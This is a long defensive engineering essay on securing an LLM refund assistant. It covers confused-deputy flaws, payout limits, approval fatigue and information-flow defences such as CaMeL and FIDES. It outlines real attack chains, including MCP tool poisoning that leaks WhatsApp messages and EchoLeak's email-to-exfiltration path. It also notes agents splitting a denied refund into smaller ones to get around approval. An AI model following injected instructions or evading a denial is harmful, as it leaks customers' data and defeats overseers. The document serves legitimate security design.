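The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) on a shared computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,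 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no good rule, because some users may legitimately write to that directory and it contains other sensitive files. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority both from its user and from its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already had that capability.

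The refund assistant has the same weakness. Suppose a customer copies an order number from a neighbour's parcel and asks where the order is going. The model requests a lookup, the service account can read every order, and the assistant replies with the neighbour's details. The team can fix this by having the orchestrator attach a short-lived credential from the customer's login to each lookup. The tool then returns order $o$ to customer $c$ only if

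$$o \in \mathrm{orders}(c),$$

where $c$ comes from the login and never from the model's text.

The six agencies describe a similar problem in a fictional company that uses an agent for procurement. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity. The tool was low-risk only when considered separately from the agent's permissions. The refund assistant's logs should record which customer each call served as well as which account made it.

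### The refund tool's blast radius

The £200 cap limits each refund, but nothing limits their number. Suppose the payment system can process 30 refunds a minute. The most the tool could pay out in an hour is

$$£200 \times 30 \times 60 = £360{,}000.$$

In general, if each refund is capped at $a$, the tool issues refunds at a rate $r$, and someone stops it after a time $T$, the loss is at most $a \times r \times T$. If the retailer normally pays 500 refunds a day averaging £40, one such hour would cost as much as 18 ordinary days. An orchestrator stuck in a loop could cause such a loss, and so could a customer who finds a message that always gets a refund and posts it online.

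Three additional limits would reduce the loss:

- A daily total of £25,000, which counts refunds when the tool accepts them. Once the tool reaches the total, further requests go to staff.
- A queue that pays one refund a minute and lets staff cancel those still waiting.
- A reversal window of 24 hours, during which the money stays with the retailer and staff can cancel the refund.

The table adds these limits one at a time. One column shows the maximum loss if staff stop the tool after an hour, and the other shows the maximum loss if a fault begins at 6 pm on Friday and nobody notices until 9 am on Monday. Both columns assume that none of Friday's total has been spent when the fault begins.

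| Limits in force | Stopped after one hour | Friday 6 pm to Monday 9 am |
|---|---|---|
| £200 cap only | £360,000 | £22,680,000 |
| With the daily total | £25,000 | £100,000 |
| With the queue as well | £12,000 | £100,000 |
| With the reversal window as well | £0 | £75,000 |

The daily total makes the biggest difference, but it resets each day, so over a weekend it applies separately on four dates. The queue and the reversal window mainly give people time to respond, so they help only if someone is watching. The fault would use up Friday's total in just over four minutes. If reaching the total alerts someone who can switch the tool off, the loss will be closer to the figure in the middle column.

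These limits also have drawbacks. After Christmas, legitimate refunds might reach £60,000 a day. Staff would have to handle more than half of that by value, and customers would wait a day longer for their money. The owner can raise the total for busy weeks, provided the model doesn't have permission to raise it.

The reviewer should also check for ways around the £200 threshold. If the tool checks each refund separately, the assistant can avoid approval for a £300 refund by making two of £150. The tool should add up all refunds on an order and refuse any that would bring the total above what the customer paid.

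Other tools need limits in other units. At 30 emails a minute, the assistant could send one customer's details to 1,800 strangers in an hour, and sent emails can't be reversed. The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires tool servers to limit the rate of calls but doesn't set a number, so the team has to choose one for each tool.

### Harmless tools that combine into a harmful one

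A tool's risk depends on the other tools the agent has, as the Model Context Protocol post explains with the example of a tool that searches emails. Looking up an order changes nothing, and sending an email reveals only what someone puts in it, but an agent with both tools can send a customer's home address to anyone. The risk is greater when the system also reads text from strangers, as the refund assistant does with old tickets.

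The reviewer can look for such combinations by asking, for each pair of tools, what would happen if the output of one became the input of the other. With $n$ tools there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the refund assistant has 12, which take perhaps half an hour to discuss. A system with 20 tools has 380. For a system that large, it is quicker to mark the tools that can read private data and those that can send or store data, and then examine every route between the two groups. In the refund assistant, this method also finds a route from order lookup to customer notes, which could put a phone number in the assistant's memory.

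The simplest way to make the email tool safer is to remove the recipient's address from its inputs. The model would supply an order number and the text, and the tool would look up the address itself. The text could still contain another customer's details, so the team also needs the restriction on order lookup. With both changes, the assistant can still do its job but can't email an order record to anyone except the customer it belongs to.

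### Tools that another company runs

Suppose the team adds parcel tracking through a delivery company's MCP server. When the orchestrator connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each. The orchestrator puts these descriptions into the model's prompt so the model can choose between tools. The delivery company therefore writes part of the prompt, even for customers who never ask about a parcel.

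A tool's description can contain instructions that steer the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to the same client as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages without notice or approval. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing.

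Tool descriptions can also steer the model by accident. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found an email-listing tool whose description included an instruction to clear messages from the inbox with another tool, "mark_email_as_handled". If another server offers a tool with the same name, the model may call the wrong one.

It remains unclear how common poisoning is. *A First Look* found suspicious descriptions or other metadata in 18 of about 31,000 entries across four registries. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found no poisoned descriptions, though the scanner could detect only overt wording. *Exposed by Design* (2026) flagged 47 of 414 servers that it tested live on the internet. The studies examined different servers with different methods, and a flag isn't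 a confirmed attack, so the rates aren't comparable.

There is better evidence that servers change. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or web address they advertised. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were probably harmless rewrites. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name, and clients that had already installed them would receive no notice. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the true rate of change may be higher.

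The MCP specification allows a server's tool list to change and says the server should notify clients that have asked for updates. It doesn't require anyone to approve the change. Software developer Simon Willison argues that clients should at least show users the tool descriptions and alert them to changes. The retailer can go further by storing a copy of every approved tool definition and having the orchestrator block any tool that no longer matches its stored copy. The blocked tool then goes back for review.

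This comparison can't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description, so the team also has to limit the server's access. The tracking server needs a parcel number, but it should not receive the customer's name or any of the retailer's credentials. The NSA cites the GitHub MCP server as a counterexample, because users grant it blanket access to their code. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy material from private repositories into public ones. The NSA advises organisations to run servers themselves where possible, which also lets them decide when to update. A server's popularity is a poor substitute for these checks, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between popularity and security problems.

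### Human approval and its error rate

A member of staff must approve refunds above £200. Approvers sometimes make mistakes, as any other component does, so this safeguard is less complete than it looks on a diagram. The best evidence about approval errors comes from coding agents, which ask users for permission far more often than the refund assistant would.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users review them carefully. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier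 requests, a pattern called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, so the two tended to miss some of the same commands.

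The experiment is limited because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic was testing its own product. The comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked legitimate commands. As Willison points out, 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

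People did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved each action individually allowed 40.3% of the requests in which an agent overreached and refused about 60%. Participants who wrote their own permission rules in advance were less protected. In the first sample of 94 people, the rules condition blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval, but only 16 people were in the rules condition. The catch rates from the two experiments, 14% and 60%, differ too much for the retailer to use either as its own estimate.

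Both the number of requests and the information on the screen affect the error rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from a model of tiring reviewers and not an experiment with people, that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Made-up figures for the retailer show how. Suppose 20 refunds a day exceed £200, two of them are wrong by £300 each, and staff with time to read catch 60% of errors. They prevent a loss of

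$$2 \times 0.60 \times £300 = £360.$$

Now suppose staff have to approve all 500 refunds. There are 51 more errors, averaging £40, but the catch rate falls to 10%. Staff now prevent

$$2 \times 0.10 \times £300 + 51 \times 0.10 \times £40 = £264.$$

Staff do 25 times as many approvals and prevent less loss. Carefully approving 500 refunds a day, at three minutes each, would also take 25 hours of work. The reviewer should compare the hours needed to handle the expected requests with the staff hours available, including on the busiest day of the year.

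*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched approval off, and in 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

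For a refund, the approver should see the order, the amount paid, any earlier refunds, the customer's evidence and the policy clause with its date. Code should fetch these from the original records. If the screen shows only the model's summary and the model used the wrong policy, the summary will mislead the approver. The interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests could also show whether an action is recoverable. At the retailer, the request would show how much time is left to cancel the refund.

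Asking users to approve larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must reflect different preferences about how to do the work, which rarely come up over a single command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting people modify a proposal. It also warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

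The reviewer should check what happens when staff refuse a request or don't reply. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a denial. If staff refuse a £250 refund, the assistant might request £125 twice, so the orchestrator should block further refunds on that order until a person reopens the case. A request that nobody answers should expire without a refund being paid.

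The choice of approver also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, choosing approvers who can judge the output, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. At the retailer, the last recommendation would exclude staff whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly.

The team can measure how often approvers catch bad refunds by adding invented ones to the queue, with payment disabled for them. If staff catch 24 of 30, the measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The test should run at the volume expected after launch and include the end of a shift. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which refunds are invented.

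### The six agencies' advice and its cost

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group the risks of agents into five categories, which the reviewer can use to check for gaps in the permission table.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, like the procurement agent.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices when building the system. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks a third-party component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
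- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or follows a harmful request. An agent that installs security updates might also delete firewall logs because an insider asked it to.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an outcome, for example because each agent keeps its own logs.

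The agencies also advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The retailer's £200 threshold fits this advice because the developers set it and code applies it.

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the refund assistant, which handles personal data and pays out money. One objection is that this gives up most of the value of agents, since the tasks worth automating often involve money, customers or live systems. The available figures support this objection only loosely. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automatic approval mode complete about 25% more code changes, but those users may already have been more productive. Vorwerck adds in *Running auto mode in production*, also published by Anthropic, that reviewing every command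 becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

If the retailer's staff take five minutes to process a refund from scratch and one minute to approve a draft, an assistant that only drafts refunds saves four-fifths of the work. But staff would then have to approve 500 drafts a day, and at that volume they stop reading them. Letting the assistant pay small refunds itself would give staff time to examine the large ones.

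The agencies' text can also be read less strictly, since it includes advice on approving high-impact actions and recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding access in stages. Risk also depends on permissions, such as the refund tool's limits. The owner could start with a £50 cap and a £5,000 daily total, have staff handle refunds beyond those limits, and raise the limits as evidence accumulates. The data are sensitive whatever the limits, so the restriction on order lookup should be in place before the first customer uses the assistant.

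## How untrusted text can reach an action

Permissions limit what the refund assistant can do, but not whose text can trigger an action. If a customer writes instructions to the assistant in a ticket, the model may follow them later while serving someone else. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document, email or tool result as an instruction even though no authorised person gave it.

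This can happen when every component works as designed. The retriever returns the ticket because it resembles the customer's question. The model follows instructions that it reads, which makes it useful. The refund tool pays a valid request for less than £200. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the developers' rules and the stranger's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and that models can't reliably tell which instructions in it carry authority. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model.

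Filters and training help, but attackers who adapt to them have repeatedly bypassed them, as SecurityWeek reported of Gemini 2.0. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". A reviewer should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text, and ask what could happen as a result.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how many components such a chain can cross. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain, which in outline ran as follows:

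1. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email, and the mail system delivers it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about internal work. The retriever places the email in the model's context next to internal files.
3. The model follows the email's text and writes an answer that refers to outside content, with confidential details attached to the reference.
4. The employee's application loads the outside content automatically when it displays the answer. The request carries the details to the outsider, and the employee has clicked nothing.

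Microsoft had three safeguards along this path: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved domains from which the application could load content. All three failed, the last because one Microsoft service on the list could forward requests to unlisted addresses, which made that service a confused deputy. Each safeguard covered one point, and none checked whether an outsider's text had shaped a request that carried internal data. A permission check at retrieval would not have helped either, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the files.

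Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such chains are possible in a mature product, but it doesn't show how often attackers use them. It was also less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest, because Willison lists similar findings in other products going back to April 2023.

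*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, Shadowleak, in a ChatGPT research agent with access to a user's Gmail. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's company could not have seen it on its own network. If another company hosts part of a system, the reviewer should check that the trace includes that part's outgoing requests.

### Labelling sources and following the labels

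The reviewer can look for such chains on the data-flow diagram. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this approach source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The reviewer labels every source as trusted or untrusted, follows each label through the system, and marks every sink that untrusted text can influence.

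Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the labels a precise form. Let $\ell(x)$ be 0 if $x$ is trusted and 1 if it is untrusted, and let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read $x$. If a component produces $y$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$\ell(y) = \max\{\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n)\}, \qquad R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n).$$

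If any input is untrusted, the whole output is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input are allowed to read the output. A summary of Alice's and Bob's tickets is therefore untrusted, and staff can read it but Alice and Bob cannot.

For the refund assistant, the labels might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developers | Trusted |
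| Refund policies | Two people in the legal department | Trusted |
| The customer's message | The customer | Untrusted |
| Past tickets | Any customer | Untrusted |
| Order records: prices and dates | The retailer's own systems | Trusted |
| Order records: delivery instructions | Whoever placed the order | Untrusted |
| Notes on customers | The model, after reading everything above | Untrusted |
| Parcel-tracking results | The delivery company | Untrusted |

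Teams are most likely to mislabel the notes, because their own system wrote them. The order records need two labels because they mix the retailer's figures with text that customers typed. Costa and colleagues label individual fields for this reason.

Applied strictly, the rule makes every action of the refund assistant untrusted, because the customer's message is in the context from the start. Costa and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the user is trustworthy, which is reasonable for an employee's assistant but not for one that serves the public. The reviewer of a public assistant therefore has to ask, at each sink, whose text could influence that step and whether that person has the right to influence it. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on their own order, but a stranger whose old ticket matched the search may not. The assistant has five sinks, four of which are tools.

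- Order lookup: untrusted text can influence the order number, and so bring another customer's data into the context unless the login limits the lookup.
- Refund: untrusted text can influence whether the assistant pays, on which order and how much. Code can settle the order and the amount, but the decision itself still depends on the model.
- Email: even if the tool takes the recipient from the order record, untrusted text can still influence the wording.
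- Notes: free text lets an instruction survive into later runs. Fixed fields, such as a date and a product code, leave it little room.
- The reply in the chat window: it can carry private details or a misleading link, and EchoLeak used the equivalent of this sink. The orchestrator can remove every link that isn't on the retailer's own list.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two published rules offer a quicker check. Willison advises users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which together he calls the "lethal trifecta". External communication includes anything that can carry data out, such as loading an image or showing a link. EchoLeak had all three, and so does the refund assistant.

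Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It allows an agent at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable form of validation. The rule is broader than the trifecta because property C also covers agents that change state without sending data out. The table applies both rules to the refund assistant and to four other systems the retailer might build.

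| System | Trifecta | Rule of Two | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund assistant | Flags it | Flags it | Leaked data and bad refunds |
| Overnight job that reads tickets and pays refunds, but sends no messages | Passes it | Flags it | A ticket triggers a bad refund |
| Tool that summarises tickets and orders for staff | Passes it | Passes it | A ticket distorts the summary, and staff approve a bad refund |
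| One job turns public reviews into notes on faulty products; another reads the notes and pays refunds | Passes both jobs | Passes both jobs if the team trusts the notes | A review triggers a bad refund days later |
| Job that reads only policies and order records, and pays refunds | Passes it | Passes it | A withdrawn policy causes wrong refunds without any attacker |

The overnight job shows the trifecta's main gap, which is that it doesn't cover harm done without data leaving the system. Willison's subject is data theft, so this is more a limit of scope than an error. Meta acknowledges some of the gaps in its own rule, including agents' mistakes and misleading answers. The pair of jobs is more troublesome, because the rule applies to one session at a time and each job satisfies it separately. Tracing labels would find the problem, since notes made from public reviews are untrusted wherever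 they end up.

The rules also leave open which property to give up. The retailer can't remove A, because the customer's message is untrusted, or B, because a refund requires the order record. That leaves C, which the team can narrow instead of removing. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent may write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The retailer could similarly restrict its refund tool to the card used for the order. Requiring human approval for every refund would formally satisfy the rule, but approval fatigue would make the check ineffective.

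### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can guarantee this with current models, so each of their six patterns gives up some generality.

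- Action selector. The model turns a message into a choice from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Text in a ticket has no effect because the model doesn't read tickets. The system can handle only the requests that its developers foresaw.
- Plan-then-execute. The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. A ticket can't add an email to the plan, though it can change what a planned email says. The agent can't change course when a result is surprising.
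- Map-reduce. A separate model run reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no, and code combines the answers. A hostile ticket can falsify only its own answer. The system can no longer notice things that depend on reading several documents together.
- Dual LLM. One model has the tools and plans the work, but never reads untrusted text. Another model reads that text and has no tools. The orchestrator stores the reader's answers as named variables, and the planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing what is in it. The planner therefore can't react to the content.
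- Code-then-execute. The planner writes a whole program that calls tools and tool-less models. This allows more complicated plans, but the planner still can't see the data.
- Context minimisation. The orchestrator deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query, so the message can't influence the reply. The reply also can't address any detail that the query left out.

Plan-then-execute protects control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not data flow (the values that pass between steps). An attacker who can't add a refund to the plan may still be able to change the order number on a refund the plan already includes.

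### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to protect both. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it works and which weakness of the dual-LLM pattern it addresses. Suppose a staff member asks a CaMeL version of the assistant to refund the customer in ticket 4417 and email them a confirmation.

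1. The planning model reads only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the order number and email address in it, looks up the order, refunds the price and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the order number and the address, a model without tools reads the ticket and returns them.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from the ticket.
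5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from against a policy that the retailer wrote. The refund tool might accept an order number from a ticket only if the order belongs to the customer who opened it. The email tool might accept only the address on that order, and otherwise ask the member of staff.

Text hidden in the ticket can't add a step, because the planning model never receives it. The hidden text can still make the model without tools return a wrong address, the weakness Debenedetti and colleagues found in the dual-LLM pattern. The check before each call is meant to stop the program from using that address.

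Defences such as CaMeL leave the agent unable to finish some tasks. The usual test is AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, with attacks planted in their data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. Two later re-runs found much lower rates, as the table shows.

| Re-run | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
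|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* (2026) | CaMeL | 0.4% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| *Kairos* | No defence | 28.3% | 72.0% | 87.0% |

Both re-runs come from teams presenting a rival defence, which had little reason to tune CaMeL. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), also from a rival team, found something similar: CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on. Differences in models and policies may explain part of the gap from 67%. The security result is much more consistent than the completion rate.

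Some of the lost tasks can't be recovered. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites the builders of another strict system, who observed that many benchmark tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow. For example, a user may ask an agent to read a bill and pay it as the bill directs, which the agent can't do if it refuses to follow instructions in documents.

Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of steps depends on what the agent reads along the way. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. A reviewer can estimate roughly how much functionality a strict design would sacrifice by taking fifty real requests for the proposed system and counting those in which untrusted text has to determine the next step.

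Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, applies the label rule while the agent runs. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable so that the planner's context stays trusted. If the planner needs information about the data, a model without tools can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy check then blocks consequential calls from an untrusted context. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. The policies are essential, since 21 injections succeeded when they were switched off. FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent without checks: 59% versus 75% of the office tasks, 41% versus 70% of the travel tasks, 53% versus 99% of the banking tasks and 48% versus 93% of the Slack tasks. A stronger model, o1, raised the FIDES travel figure to 68%, so part of the shortfall comes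 from models that handle variables poorly and should shrink as models improve.

Three other findings should make a reviewer careful with such figures.

An agent can get a perfect security score by doing very little. In *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks, *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a filter that removes every tool a task doesn't appear to need. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. With a rule-based gate in the same study, 0.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.7% of tasks. However, the gate checked fields with names such as "recipient", while the email tool's fields were called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". Reviewers should compare the fields in each policy with those in the tool's definition, which would have revealed this gap.

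Benchmarks can also overstate how well a defence works. The tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) change more during a run than those in AgentDojo. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

Finally, when a fixed plan has branches, untrusted text can determine which branch the agent takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation, and another model identifies which situation applies. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, and injected instructions could not add new steps. But misleading content on the screen could still lead the agent to take a harmful branch of its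 plan. Foerster and colleagues left out policies on data, partly because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. The retailer is in a better position to use such policies because a refund does have a fixed meaning.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of model calls and requires an organisation with hundreds of tools to maintain a policy for each. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's initial message. This is reasonable for the request about ticket 4417, which a member of staff typed. In the public version of the assistant, a customer writes the message, so a planner that reads it has already read untrusted text.

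### What vendors have put into products

Google uses several weaker defences together. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five that it added to Gemini, on top of training the model with examples of attacks:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove what they find.
- Reminders around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
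- A sanitiser blocks outside images and removes suspicious links from answers.
- The user has to confirm risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
- Notifications tell users when a defence has stopped something.

The classifiers and reminders are meant to keep the model from following injected text. The sanitiser and the confirmations still work if the model follows it anyway, and Google says the sanitiser makes an EchoLeak-style leak through images impossible in Gemini. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that a central policy engine now controls which tools the assistant may use together. Google can change the engine's settings faster than it can retrain a model. Neither post reports how often attacks still succeed. The layers reduce usefulness less than CaMeL does, but they remove some images and links, classifiers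 remove some harmless content by mistake, and users are interrupted, which leads to approval fatigue if it happens often.

Chrome's browsing agent comes closer to a structural defence. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a critic, a separate model that approves or vetoes each action the agent proposes. Google based it partly on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. This avoids the kind of common cause that defeated the retailer's checker. However, the critic also has less information to judge with, and it can still make mistakes because it is a model. Chrome also restricts which websites the agent may read and act on during a task, though the first version tracked only the sites it could act on. Google Cloud lists the critic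 as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

Microsoft has made the stricter approach available to other developers. In May 2026, it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It has also described prototypes for its coding assistant and for MCP. The availability of FIDES is little evidence of how widely it is used, and a team that adopts it still has to label its data and write its policies.

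For any of these products, the reviewer should write down exactly what the vendor guarantees. OpenAI sets a good example with its link safeguard, which is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address. The company states that the safeguard doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or browsing safe in general.

### A safer design for the refund assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot much like the refund assistant. It answers questions and files returns for a furniture retailer. They suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns for it, and consider injected text in its retrieved documents unlikely because the company's own employees write them. That reasoning holds only if the collection excludes product reviews. Past tickets carry the same risk, and removing customers' names from them doesn't help because any injected text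 remains.

The easiest improvement is therefore to stop the assistant from searching other customers' tickets. Those tickets sometimes contain a useful precedent, but refunds should follow the policies anyway. The team should also delete notes that the model wrote after reading tickets.

The customer's own message remains. A stricter design would handle it as follows:

1. Code identifies the customer from the login and lists that customer's orders.
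2. A model without tools reads the message and fills in a form with one order from the list and one of four reasons: damaged, missing, late or unwanted.
3. The orchestrator removes the message from the context.
4. Another model reads the form, the order record without its free-text fields, and the current policy, and decides whether a refund is due.
5. The refund tool takes the amount from the order record and pays the original card.
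6. The orchestrator fills in a reply template with the decision and the policy clause.

If the customer has three orders, the form has 12 possible values, so the message can pass on at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of information. The customer can still pick a false reason, for example by lying about a cracked lid, but 3.6 bits is not enough to express an instruction. OpenAI compares this to a human support agent who can give refunds. The agent's employer expects some customers to mislead the agent and limits how much the agent can pay out. The refund tool's daily total and reversal window limit losses here in the same way.

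The form makes the assistant less flexible. A customer whose replacement kettle also arrived broken, and in the wrong colour, fits none of the four reasons well and has to go to staff. If 15% of the 500 daily refunds are like this, staff handle 75 cases at five minutes each, or a little over six hours a day. The team can reduce that by adding reasons to the form as staff learn what customers ask for, and a customer's message can still only select a reason from the list.

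## Methods for finding hazards in the design

The stricter design of the refund assistant was developed with one kind of threat in mind, hostile text. In this design, one model turns the customer's message into a form, another model decides from the form, the order record and the policy, and code pays the refund. Many problems can arise without an attacker, and a reviewer who lists only those that come to mind will miss some. Safety engineers and software architects have methods for searching a design systematically. The table shows where three of these methods start and one problem that each finds in the stricter design.

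| Method | Starts from | A problem it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Each part and the ways it can fail | A restart resets the counter behind the daily total, so the limit on losses disappears |
| System-theoretic process analysis | The losses to prevent and the actions that could cause them | The retailer refunds one kettle twice although every part works |
| Architecture tradeoff analysis | The qualities that people want from the system | After a policy change, the assistant applies the old policy for most of a day |

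### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, called failure modes, and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it among the basic tools of safety-critical design.

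Analysts usually score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity $S$, occurrence $O$ (how often it happens) and detection $D$, where 10 means that nobody is likely to notice in time. The product is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

With made-up scores, part of the table for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
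|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Returns a withdrawn clause | Wrong decisions until someone notices | 6 | 5 | 9 | 270 |
| Form-filling model | Picks the wrong reason | A decision under the wrong clause | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |
| Deciding model | Overlooks an exception | One wrong refund | 4 | 5 | 7 | 140 |
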